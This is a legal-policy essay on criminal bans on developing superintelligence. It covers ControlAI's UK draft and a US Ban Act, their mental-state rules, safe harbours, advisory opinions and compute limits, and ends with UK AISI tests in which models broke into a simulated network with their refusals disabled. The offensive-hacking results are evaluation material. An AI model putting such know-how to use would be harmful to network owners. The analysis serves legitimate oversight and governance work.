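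Under one version of the main offence in ControlAI's draft, clause 7(1)(a), a person must "intentionally engage in activities designed to" develop or facilitate superintelligence. The clause does not specify who must have designed the activities for that purpose. For example, a contractor might clean data for a project whose director secretly hopes to build a superintelligence. On a literal reading, the contractor is guilty, because he works intentionally and the director designed the work with that aim. Pell mentions American courts that struck down paraphernalia laws for making one person's guilt depend on another's intent, and Indiana's law survived partly because it avoided this. Changing the text to "with the purpose of developing" would solve the problem.

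Paragraph (b) requires only "reckless disregard", which clause 8 defines in a way that English criminal lawyers would not expect. The prosecution must show that there was a substantial risk, and that the person either went ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. Someone who never noticed the risk can therefore be guilty.

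The House of Lords rejected a similar rule in R v G (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out, but it spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Under a 1981 decision, a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk was reckless, and the jury had to ignore the boys' age. The Lords overruled that decision and held that a defendant is reckless about a result only if he is aware of the risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take it.

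R v G interpreted the word "reckless" in a statute on criminal damage, so Parliament remains free to define it differently in another Act. Clause 8 is also fairer than the 1981 rule, because it compares the defendant with someone who has the same knowledge and resources. A company that spends a billion pounds on a training run without asking what it might produce has made a choice that the boys in R v G did not make. But the label "reckless" is misleading, because failing to consider a risk that a reasonable person would have considered is normally called negligence.

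Negligence can already lead to a life sentence in England, the maximum for manslaughter of the kind in Misra. But that offence requires a death and gross negligence, while Clause 8 requires neither harm nor an especially bad departure from what a reasonable developer would do. The reasonable developer standard is also unsettled. Out-Law News reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examined civil liability for AI, expects the meaning of "reasonable skill and care" in this field to keep changing.

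Some American judges have doubted whether negligence wording is clear enough even for a minor offence. *The Casbah, Inc. v. Thone* (1981) records that a Nebraska trial court struck the words "reasonably should know" from a paraphernalia law as unconstitutionally vague. This ruling is unusual, and English courts would not follow it after *Misra*.

Two presumptions make clause 8 stricter than it first appears. Clause 8(2) presumes a substantial risk if the developer's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or has some material link to one. Hacking is one of those skills, and new general-purpose models are usually better at it than the models they replace, so the presumption would apply to most leading developers most of the time. It also depends on what the finished model can do, so a developer may not know at the start of a training run whether it will apply.

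Clause 8(3) covers the other half of the test, reckless disregard. A developer's breach of the Home Secretary's rules on precautions is enough to prove it if the breach is materially connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. If a laboratory fails to filter hacking manuals out of its training data as the rules require, and its model becomes better at hacking, the two presumptions together would establish both the risk and the reckless disregard. Someone who had no idea that superintelligence was possible could therefore receive a life sentence for breaching the filtering rules.

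The laboratory could respond with its own evidence. Clause 8(4) requires the court to consider any extra precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. Precautions count only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence rather than to manage it afterwards, so training a smaller model would help the defence but an emergency shutdown switch would not.

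It is less clear whether a developer may contest the presumption of substantial risk. Clause 8(3) includes the words "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but clause 8(2) omits them, which suggests that the drafters meant the presumption of substantial risk to be conclusive. A British court would probably try to avoid that reading because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In the United States, a similar provision would face a serious constitutional challenge. Since Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), a judge may not tell a jury that it must presume an element of the crime in a way that relieves prosecutors of proving it.

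Clause 7(3) creates another odd difference between the two versions of the offence. It bars only defendants charged with intentional development from relying on the benefits of the work. A defendant charged with recklessness could still argue that a reasonable person would have taken the risk because the model was likely to help cure diseases. Prosecutors could prevent that argument by charging intentional development, if they had the evidence.

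Clause 22 extends liability to individuals who help. Anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. The clause requires no particular state of mind. A technician who replaces faulty cables in a data centre contributes to whatever the customers do there. To escape, an individual must show three things:

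- that she had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" amount or contribute to an offence
- that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so
- that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

She needs all three. The word "might" makes the second especially hard to show for anyone who works at a leading AI company, since the heads of several such companies have publicly said they are trying to build superintelligence. The third assumes that a technician has steps she can take. In Park, by contrast, prosecutors had to prove that the executive had the authority to prevent the violation.

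English law normally requires prosecutors to prove guilt, and courts have often limited the effect of statutes that shift this burden to the defendant. In R v Lambert (2001), a man carrying two kilograms of cocaine said he did not know what was in his bag. The statute required him to prove this, and the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought human rights law required them to interpret the statute so that he only had to produce some evidence that he did not know. The prosecution would then have to disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt.

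The House of Lords did not always reduce the burden of proof that a statute placed on the accused. In 2003 it said that a trader accused of selling counterfeit goods could fairly be required to prove that he reasonably believed them genuine, because he knows where he got his stock. In Sheldrake v DPP (2004), it upheld a rule that a drunk person in charge of a car must prove that there was no likelihood of his driving it. In a case heard with Sheldrake, it reduced the burden for people accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, who faced up to ten years in prison. They needed only to raise evidence for their defence, which the prosecution then had to disprove.

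The courts would probably give clause 22 the milder reading as well, because the sentence is as high as in Lambert and an employee may have no access to the evidence that would clear her. The government's best argument against this concerns the third requirement, since a person is well placed to prove what steps she took. Even under the milder reading, prosecutors could secure a conviction by proving that she failed to meet just one of the three requirements.

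### The case for strict liability

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a LessWrong post by someone who has worked as a corporate lawyer, favours strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. It argues that companies will follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax, and that a ban they avoid 80% of the time is useless if a single failure could be fatal. Under strict liability, a company could not excuse itself by saying it never meant to cross the line, and it would gain no advantage from not testing.

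The post also calls for precise thresholds like those used in nuclear and missile controls, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, it suggests thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help or systematic deception, but only as illustrations.

The post cites mostly civil precedents, such as European data protection law, which leads to fines, and product liability, which leads to compensation. It also says that supplying restricted software without an export licence is an offence in the United States regardless of intent. That is true of civil penalties, but Pulungan and Wu found that imprisonment under those laws requires proof of wilfulness. The author expects an AI ban to take the form of product safety law with fines.

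A criminal ban with strict liability would lack a mental-state requirement, one of the features that most help a vague law withstand challenge. Colautti is the clearest example of the risk, because the US Supreme Court objected to a vague standard combined with guilt for honest mistakes. In Boyce, the Court upheld a regulation partly because the company could be convicted only if it knew of a safer route or wilfully failed to look for one. Courts also resist strict liability for serious crimes even when the wording is clear. In 1969 the House of Lords cleared Stephanie Sweet, a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge, although the statute mentioned no mental state. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1985 that a law may not imprison people without some kind of fault.

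These objections are much weaker if a developer can check the threshold in advance. A company can count operations, so strict liability for exceeding 10²⁵ of them would rarely surprise anyone, and a modest fine for a mistake would be easy to defend. An ability threshold can be just as precise and still be unfair, because the company discovers the ability only after training. The post does not distinguish between the two kinds of threshold.

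Some commenters on the post wanted less precision. One suggested that governments publish a long list of forbidden methods and also forbid any new way to build a superintelligence. Another, who works in Tokyo, praised the Japanese tax authority for punishing companies that follow the wording of a rule but violate its spirit. Either approach might work for a regulator that issues orders or collects money. But a criminal court would violate the legality principle if it punished someone for using an unlisted method merely because it resembled the listed ones. The author replied that company lawyers will look for loopholes in any text, which is a reason to write it well.

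### A forecast of 2%, 20% or 60%

Suppose a laboratory estimates the chance that a training run will produce a system the law prohibits, then goes ahead and produces one. Assume the definition is clear, so that only the laboratory's state of mind is in dispute. The table shows the likely legal outcome for three different forecasts, and for a laboratory that chose not to make one.

| Rule | 2% | 20% | 60% | No forecast |
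|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guilty only if it wanted such a system | The same | The same | The same |
| Knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Recklessness, as in R v G or the Model Penal Code | Arguable | Probably guilty | Guilty | Not guilty unless staff saw the risk some other way |
| "Reckless disregard", clause 8 | Arguable, with a presumption against it | Probably guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty |
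| Negligence | Arguable | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty if a reasonable laboratory would have found a substantial risk |
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Under a purpose rule, only the laboratory's aim matters, whatever the forecast. If the authorities stopped the run halfway, an American court could usually convict only under this rule, because an attempt normally requires an intention to bring about the result. The UK draft avoids this gap because clause 7 punishes the activity whether or not it succeeds.

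No one in the table would be guilty under the knowledge rule, which requires practical certainty, something like 99% rather than 60%. A ban limited to knowing development would almost never apply to the first superintelligence, because nobody could be that sure what a new kind of system would do. Wilful blindness doesn't change this, since the laboratory that made no forecast had no existing fact to avoid learning. The doctrine could matter after training ends, if the laboratory then refused to test the model.

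Recklessness requires a substantial risk, but courts set no fixed percentage for it, and a smaller chance is enough when the possible harm is greater. In Commonwealth v. Malone (1946), a teenager playing a form of Russian roulette put one bullet in a revolver with five chambers, held it against his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court called the consequences at least 60% certain and upheld his conviction for murder. Few people would accept the same game with fifty chambers and one pull of the trigger, a 2% risk.

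The defence would reply, fairly, that a 2% chance of producing a prohibited system is not a 2% chance of killing someone, and that companies run smaller risks of serious harm every day. But a laboratory seldom trains only one model. If it does ten training runs in a year, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one prohibited system is about 18%. After 35 runs it is slightly more than half. A legislature would need to decide whether courts should judge each run separately or the programme as a whole, because a company could otherwise divide one risky project into many small ones.

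Under strict liability, a laboratory is guilty if its run produces a prohibited system and not guilty if it doesn't, whether the chance of producing one was 2% or 60%. A careful laboratory can therefore be guilty because of bad luck. Its caution makes conviction much less likely, but the laboratory can eliminate the risk only by stopping the run.

The last column shows a serious weakness in any rule that requires awareness of the risk. A laboratory that records a 20% risk estimate in a memo creates the best evidence against itself, while a competitor that trains the same model and writes nothing may be acquitted. Under R v G or the Model Penal Code, prosecutors would have to find other evidence that the competitor's staff saw the danger, such as a worried message or the company's public statements. Clause 8 removes this advantage of writing nothing, because failing to consider the risk is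 itself a ground for guilt, and a rich laboratory has the resources to consider it.

A legislature that wants to reserve long sentences for people who knew of the risk could close the gap with a separate duty to make a forecast before every large run and file it with the regulator. A company knows whether it has filed a forecast, so strict liability for failing to file would surprise nobody. If the company went ahead with the run, the forecast would also remove any doubt about what it knew. Companies could choose methods that produce low estimates, so the regulator would need to specify the method and check past forecasts against what the models did.

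## The record of safe harbours and advisory opinions

A laboratory that files a forecast with its regulator will want to know whether the regulator thinks the planned run is legal. Existing programmes give businesses legal guidance in two ways. A safe harbour is a published description of conduct that is exempt from punishment, and it protects anyone who meets the description, without their having to ask. An advisory opinion is an official answer to one party about one plan. Either could help a loosely worded ban survive in an American court, since the court in *Hoffman Estates* treated a company's ability to ask an agency for clarification as a reason to tolerate less precise wording.

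### Health-care kickbacks

American law makes it a felony, with up to ten years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully pay someone for referring business that a federal health programme pays for. Payment means anything of value, so the law could apply to a hospital that rents an office cheaply to a doctor who refers patients to it. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write safe harbours, which protect arrangements that meet every listed condition, and the first set appeared in 1991. The safe harbour for office space requires a signed lease of at least a year, with the rent set in advance at fair market value and unconnected to referrals. A landlord who misses a condition loses the protection but has not necessarily committed a crime, because prosecutors must still prove intent.

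A party whose arrangement fits no safe harbour can ask the department's inspector general for an opinion, under a procedure that Congress created in 1996. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Opinions FAQs*, applicants must identify themselves, describe the arrangement in detail and attach the contracts or drafts of them. A company's chief executive must certify that the description is true and complete and that the company plans in good faith to go ahead, though the plan may be conditional on a favourable opinion. Lying about the description carries criminal penalties. The office refuses hypothetical cases, general questions of interpretation and questions about other parties' arrangements. It also will not rule on fair market value, although several safe harbours depend on it.

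Applicants get a first response within ten business days, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Opinion Process*. The statute allows 60 days for the opinion itself, but this excludes time the office spends waiting for more information or for an outside expert, and the total wait can be far longer. Pfizer asked in June 2019 whether it could help patients pay their share of the cost of a heart drug with a list price of $225,000 a year, and received an unfavourable opinion 15 months later. A federal appeals court upheld the office's reading of the law in 2022. Simple requests cost $5,000 to $8,000 and complex ones about $10,000 or more. The office issues a dozen or two opinions in a typical year and publishes them without the parties' names.

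A favourable opinion binds only HHS and the applicant. It protects the applicant from the office's own sanctions, such as fines and exclusion from federal health programmes, but the Justice Department can still bring criminal charges. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that a company acted wilfully if government lawyers had approved its plan knowing all the facts. But the Ban Act's penalties reportedly extend to recklessness, so an AI company could not count on prosecutors having to prove wilfulness. To protect companies from prosecution, an opinion under an AI ban would need to bind the prosecutors.

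Other companies may read a published opinion, but they may not rely on it or offer it as evidence that they obeyed the law. An unfavourable opinion does not forbid the plan or amount to a finding of guilt, because the office does not rule on intent. Nobody can use a company's failure to ask for an opinion as evidence that it meant to break the law.

Applicants can withdraw a request before the office answers. If they do, the office can still keep their papers and use them "for any governmental purposes", under a 2006 text in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agency rules. This gives a company that suspects the answer will be no a reason not to ask.

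### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The Justice Department both prosecutes the crime and issues advisory opinions on it, so a company can get its answer from the agency that might charge it. The company must describe a real transaction that has not happened yet. Within 30 days of receiving the information it needs, the department states whether, under its "present enforcement policy", the transaction would violate the Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company can rely only on a signed letter, not on oral clearance.

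If the US Department of Justice approves a company's planned conduct in an advisory opinion under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), a court will presume that the conduct is lawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption*, the government can overcome this by showing that the conduct was more likely than not unlawful. The court must also consider whether the company gave accurate and complete information and kept to the plan it had described. *US DOJ breaks six year hiatus with FCPA advisory opinion*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, therefore overstates the protection when it describes it as immunity. In a criminal trial the presumption adds almost nothing, since prosecutors already have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The opinion's value is mostly practical, because the department is unlikely to prosecute conduct it has just approved.

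Few companies use the procedure. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, counted 37 opinions since 1993 in its guide *FCPA Opinion Procedure Releases*, and the department then issued none between 2014 and 2020. Each time the department requests more information, its 30-day deadline is extended (Norton Rose Fulbright). A company that asks for an opinion may also end up reporting itself, if the department decides that the plan would be a crime (Corporate Compliance Insights' *FCPA Opinion Procedure Release*).

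The department can be quick in an emergency. A foreign navy had detained a ship and jailed its captain, who was seriously ill, and a middleman wanted $175,000 in cash to free them. The department told the shipowner within days that it would not prosecute the company for paying, and published its formal opinion in January 2022.

The Justice Department also rules on intent, which the health-care office will not do. In 2013 the department told a lawyer that he could pay for medical treatment for a foreign official's daughter, partly because the official had no role in choosing the lawyer's firm for government work. An AI agency could also state that a project with a certain purpose is lawful. But it would have to rely on the company's description of that purpose, and its answer would not protect the company if the description was false.

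A general announcement about enforcement doesn't protect people the way an advisory opinion does. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause on new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and in June the Justice Department issued narrower guidelines. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could face trial under the next president.

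### Export classifications

The State Department rules on whether a product belongs on the Munitions List. The ruling concerns the product rather than the person who asked. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, submits a form giving the product's specifications, design history and buyers. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments. Its rules provide for a preliminary response within ten working days, and an applicant who has no ruling after 45 days may ask for faster treatment. Applicants can also ask a more senior official to reconsider a ruling.

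The department now posts its rulings online with the names of the product and the manufacturer. If it had done so earlier, Pulungan would not have been uncertain about the riflescope. In Wu, a defendant could have asked for a ruling but did not, and the judges counted that against the defendant.

This system would suit finished AI models but not training runs. A hospital could look up a model it had downloaded, as an exporter looks up a gunsight, without applying for its own opinion. The State Department will also give an opinion on whether it would be likely to license a planned export, but that opinion does not bind the department.

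### Relying on official advice

A defendant who followed official advice may have a defence even if no statute set up an advice programme. In Raley v. Ohio (1959), the chairman of a state commission on subversive activities had led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute had removed that right by granting witnesses immunity, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions for refusals based on the commission's advice, comparing such convictions to entrapment.

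Cox v. Louisiana (1965) applied the same rule to a vague word in a statute that forbade demonstrations "near" a courthouse. The police chief in Baton Rouge let civil rights protesters gather across the street, about 100 feet from the courthouse steps, and the state then convicted their leader of demonstrating near it. The Court reversed the conviction because officials had in effect told the protesters that their location was not "near" the courthouse. If a ban on superintelligence used a word like "substantial", a laboratory would gain the same kind of protection when an official told it that its plan did not meet that threshold.

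Advice can also come from published rules. In United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973), the government prosecuted a company under an 1899 statute for discharging waste into a river. For decades the Army Corps of Engineers had interpreted the statute to cover only waste that obstructed shipping. The Supreme Court rejected that interpretation but held that the company could try to prove, in its defence, that the Corps had misled it.

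Section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code provides a general defence for a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement must come from a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for the offence. The defendant has to prove the reliance. A private lawyer's opinion does not qualify, and most federal courts also reject assurances from officials who have no authority over the law in question. A government scientist's assurance that a tested model looks fine would therefore give its developer little protection, unless the statute made that scientist's agency responsible for interpreting the ban.

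English law gives less protection to people who rely on official advice. An official's mistaken advice normally reduces the sentence rather than excusing the crime, although a judge may stop a prosecution that would be unfair. In Postermobile v Brent (1997), council officers told an advertising company that its temporary hoardings needed no consent, and the council then prosecuted it for not having consent. The High Court stopped the case. A developer facing a possible life sentence under the UK Bill would want more certain protection than a judge's discretion.

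### The bump-stock reversal

A bump stock is a sliding rifle stock that uses recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger. Between 2008 and 2017 the federal firearms bureau (ATF) issued ten letters classifying various bump stocks as lawful accessories rather than machine guns. On 1 October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks in an attack that killed 58 people that night. In December 2018 the ATF reversed its position by regulation.

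The bureau estimated that Americans owned up to 520,000 of the devices. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, after which possession could lead to ten years in prison. It did not threaten anyone over earlier ownership. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun shop owner, handed in two and sued. In Garland v. Cargill (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute did not cover bump stocks, as the bureau had concluded in its letters before reversing itself by regulation.

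The ATF handled the change fairly in giving owners a date and a clear instruction, but people who obeyed destroyed lawful property because the agency had misread the statute. People who invest in reliance on an agency's letter can lose more. The ATF approved an earlier device by the inventor William Akins in 2002, then reversed itself in 2006 after he had gone into business, and the courts refused him compensation. Similarly, a laboratory that spent a billion dollars on a training run after receiving an opinion could still lose that money, even if the opinion kept its staff out of prison.

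An agency might also read "exceeds human cognitive ability" too leniently, and a court might later adopt a stricter reading, since courts decide for themselves what a criminal statute means. Congress should therefore provide that a company keeps its protection for whatever it did before the court's decision. The Model Penal Code's defence would probably lead to the same result, but the company would have to prove the defence at trial.

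### What courts and prosecutors can say in advance

A company might prefer a judge's answer to an agency's, but federal courts cannot give advisory opinions because the Constitution limits them to actual "cases" and "controversies". In 1793 George Washington's government sent the Supreme Court justices 29 questions about its duties as a neutral country in the war between Britain and France, and they declined to answer. A company that faced a credible threat of prosecution could sue before it started a training run. The judge could rule on what the statute meant or whether it was valid, but would not certify a plan as lawful merely because the company wanted reassurance.

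In England, a court order led prosecutors to publish guidance on prosecuting assisted suicide. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, expected that she would one day want to travel to Switzerland to end her life. She wanted to know whether her husband would face charges for helping her make the journey, since assisting a suicide carries up to 14 years in prison. The House of Lords had held in 2001 that the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, could not promise immunity for a crime that nobody had committed yet. In R (Purdy) v DPP (2009), the Lords required the Director only to publish the factors he would consider in deciding whether to prosecute. The policy of February 2010 lists 16 factors in favour of prosecution and six against.

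Purdy's husband could use the list to judge his risk of prosecution, but it did not guarantee that he would avoid it. A similar list for the UK Bill might include a published safety plan as a factor against prosecution and a cancelled evaluation as a factor in favour. A court would be less likely to order prosecutors to publish such a list, because Purdy relied on her right to respect for private life, and a company planning a training run has no comparable right at stake.

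ControlAI's draft would also weaken any such policy because it doesn't require the Director's consent for a prosecution, as the law on assisting suicide does. English law generally lets private citizens start prosecutions, so a campaign group could prosecute an AI company that had met every condition in the policy. The Director could take over the case and stop it, but a clause requiring consent would be simpler.

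### What the two bills offer

The UK draft has no procedure for an advance ruling, so an AI company would have to work out its legal position from several provisions that give partial warning.

Under clause 7(3), voluntary codes give no protection against a charge of intentional development. The exclusion makes sense, because companies could otherwise write their own exemption from a serious crime. It applies only to codes and commitments "not required by or under an enactment", so Parliament could still create an official code and make compliance a defence, though the draft does not do so.

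The precautions under clause 13 come closest to an official code. The Home Secretary must prescribe them by regulation, and they must cover filtering training data, avoiding rewards for dangerous skills, and managing other abilities that could carry over into those skills. Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a statement of the threats they address, how each precaution is supposed to reduce those threats, and the evidence that the precautions together are adequate and go no further than necessary. Engineers could learn a good deal about the government's concerns from this statement, which the Home Secretary must review at least every six months.

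Following the prescribed precautions is not a defence, however. A breach can be enough to prove reckless disregard, but no clause provides that compliance disproves it, and clause 8(4), which requires the court to consider a developer's precautions, mentions only those "beyond those prescribed". A court would surely consider compliance when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. But a company that did everything the regulations required could still be tried for the main offence, even if its test scores were below every published threshold. Parliament could fix this by making full compliance, with honest reporting of test results, a defence to the reckless version of the offence.

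Suppliers of computing capacity get more guidance than the developers who use it, because clause 12 requires the Home Secretary to publish guidance on what should make suppliers suspect a customer. Developers could also read this guidance to learn which activities officials find suspicious, but it would not bind the Home Secretary in their favour.

Clause 23 requires regulations for self-reporting accidents, so that fear of charges does not stop people from disclosing unintended results. To be protected, people who report must show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. A person who informs on someone else's offence before coming under investigation can also get reduced liability. The clause does not specify whether someone who reports an accident gets immunity or only a lighter penalty. This matters because clause 37 allows the authorities to prosecute using information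 obtained under this part of the Act. Until the regulations settle the question, a lawyer might well advise a company not to report.

The whistle-blower protection in clause 24 also has a drafting problem. It offers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the draft, which covers enforcement, but the offences of developing and operating superintelligence are in Part 2. Read literally, the clause would protect an engineer who reported her employer from a charge of obstructing an inspector, but she could still be charged under Part 2 and face a life sentence.

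A suspension notice under clause 26 gives specific warning. The Home Secretary can order a person to stop an activity if he or she reasonably believes that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice must state the grounds and identify the activity. Unlike an emergency order under clause 29, it has no maximum duration. A developer that receives a notice and carries on can hardly claim surprise. A developer can infer much less from not receiving one, because officials may be unaware of the project. The Home Secretary has no duty to reply if a developer writes to describe its plans.

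The Ban Act's approval process, as Roll Call described it, is closer to an advance ruling, because the new department would review both the plan and the finished model. The sponsors' summary refers to "model review processes" (Sanders and Casar) but contains no promise of advisory opinions or safe harbours.

Internal use counts as deployment in Reason's account, so a company that let its own programmers use a new model for three months while it waited for final approval might already have broken the ban on precursor traits. It is also unclear whether approval of a plan would protect the company if the finished model turned out to have such a trait, because the ban on those traits is separate and permanent. One sentence in the bill could settle how the two provisions interact.

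### Limits on computation as a safe harbour

A limit on training computation is the easiest safe harbour to use because engineers can check in advance whether a training run will stay below it. The proposals set different limits. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would apply above 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills. That threshold is ten times the Ban Act's limit and a hundred times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

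None of these numbers is yet a safe harbour from a criminal ban. A developer that stays below the Ban Act's limit avoids the pause, but a small model that can break into computers still has a forbidden trait. To create a safe harbour, Congress would have to add that nobody commits the development offence by training below the limit. It could still forbid people to keep or use a small model once they learned it had one of the traits. The developer would know in advance that training was lawful, and would get a clear warning before anything else became a crime.

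The limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a run just below the limit produces a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition by regulation, but Congress must approve it, which prevents sudden changes but causes delay. A statute could instead lower the limit on dates fixed in advance. This would give companies years of notice, but the schedule would be wrong if progress changed pace.

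A legislature also has to decide which computation counts toward the limit. Two training runs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations are each below the Ban Act's limit, but a company might merge the two models afterwards. It could also stop the main run early and continue with months of further training that it describes as a separate project. The count should include every run whose weights end up in the final model. Training data generated by other models is harder to deal with, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, and counting the computation behind all of it would put almost every new model over the limit. It would be more practical to count only the computation behind data generated for the project.

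### Abuses and remedies

A company trying to evade a ban could misuse each of these devices, but most of the remedies already exist in at least one programme.

| Abuse | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | The request leaves out an alarming test result | The opinion covers only the facts disclosed, and a material omission cancels it from the start |
| Splitting | Separate requests cover the data, the training and the software that links the models | The applicant must describe the whole project and list its earlier requests |
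| Outdated opinions | A company uses a 2027 opinion to train a stronger model in 2030 | An expiry date, a duty to report new results, and withdrawal for the future only |
| Building just under a limit | One large run becomes two smaller ones | The law adds linked runs together and protects no step taken to evade the limit |

The first remedy has worked against a real applicant. In 2006 the health-care office issued an opinion approving a plan by Caring Voice Coalition, a charity that used money from drug companies to help patients pay for medicines. The approval depended on the charity's independence from its donors. The office later found that the charity had given donors data that could show them how many of its grants went to patients taking the donors' own drugs. In November 2017 it cancelled the opinion retroactively to the day it was issued, because the charity had not fully disclosed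 the facts, and the charity soon stopped giving aid. But the opinion had stood for 11 years, which is a very long time in AI. An AI agency would have to check the facts itself, by inspection or repeated testing, instead of relying on the applicant's certificate.

The health-care office may end or change an opinion if the law, the technology or the arrangement has changed, but it will not act against anything the applicant did in good-faith reliance on the opinion, provided the applicant stops promptly once notified. The office does not look for such changes itself. For AI, a fixed expiry date and a duty to report changes would be safer, since a new training method can make a previously harmless plan dangerous.

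Banking law shows how to deal with splitting. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove he knew the splitting itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. The offence still gives fair notice, because a person knows why she is splitting the transaction.

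The Ban Act's word "circumvent" needs a similar explanation. If the statute defined it as dividing, relabelling or concealing work so that the count comes out too low, an engineer could tell that planning a single run just under the limit is legal, while dividing a larger run and hiding the connection is not. Losing a safe harbour should not by itself amount to guilt. Prosecutors would still have to prove the underlying offence, as with the lease that fails one condition.

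Some companies might file a dozen slightly different plans to find the ban's boundary by seeing which ones the agency refuses. Requiring plans to be genuine makes this harder. A fee also helps, though $10,000 would not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The agency could limit each company to one open request per project.

### One request, from filing to withdrawal

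Suppose the Ban Act's pause has ended and Congress has added an opinion procedure with the health-care programme's time limits. A federally chartered company wants to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model for designing medicines. On 1 March it requests an opinion, describing the training data, the purpose, the planned computation, the 200 chemists who will use the model and every test result from the previous version, including a poor result on computer hacking. The chief executive certifies that the account is complete.

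The agency accepts the request on 15 March. On 1 April it sends the previous model to outside examiners and stops the clock for 45 days while they test it. The opinion arrives on 28 June, on the sixtieth counted day but almost four months after the filing. That wait would hurt a company racing its rivals, and some companies would be tempted to start without an answer.

The agency can promise not to treat the training as a crime if the company meets certain conditions, though it cannot promise that a model nobody has trained yet will lack the forbidden traits. The run must stay within 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The company must test the model for hacking at fixed points, stop if the score passes a stated limit, and report any unexpected result within three days. The opinion binds the Justice Department and expires after a year. Engineers can check the score against the limit instead of guessing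 what "could lead to" superintelligence means, but the score's usefulness depends on the quality of the test.

Training starts on 1 July on ten thousand chips. On 28 August, about two-thirds of the way through, the model's hacking score passes the mark. The company stops the run and reports the score. The agency withdraws the opinion on 4 September and gives the company 14 days to move the partly trained model to secure storage or delete it.

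Everything the company did up to 4 September remains protected, including the training that produced the dangerous ability. If it resumes the run on 5 September, it has no protection and can hardly claim that it did not know the risk. The statute should also prevent prosecutors from using the company's report to charge it for what it did during the protected period. Otherwise the company's lawyers would advise it to test as little as the conditions allowed.

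Publication is more difficult. The health-care office removes names before it posts an opinion, which works because there are thousands of hospitals and clinics. Only a handful of companies can afford a run of this size, so readers would guess which one had asked. Rivals and hostile governments would also learn from a full account of the August result that this training method produces a capable hacker. Publishing the test questions would help the next applicant cheat.

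The agency could immediately publish its legal reasoning and the type of conditions, and withhold the method, the scores and the test questions. It could show more to other chartered developers under a duty of confidence, since they might be about to use the same method. The UK draft's inspection rules are more secretive. Secrecy is tolerable as long as the withheld material affects only a company that has received its own instructions. If officials decided after the August result that the method was illegal for everyone, they would have to announce that decision before charging anyone else with using it.

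## Tests and forecasts of AI systems

An agency can tell a company to stop training when its model reaches a certain hacking score, but this works only if the score is reliable and the company has some idea beforehand of how high it will go. Test results from 2025 and 2026 partly answer the factual question of whether a developer could know, before or during training, that a model would fall within a ban.

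### A sudden result on a hard test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break into it. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months on the network and that its chief executive expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

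Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would start. But they had no internet access, and, unlike in earlier tests, AISI had not planted a weak route for them to find. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

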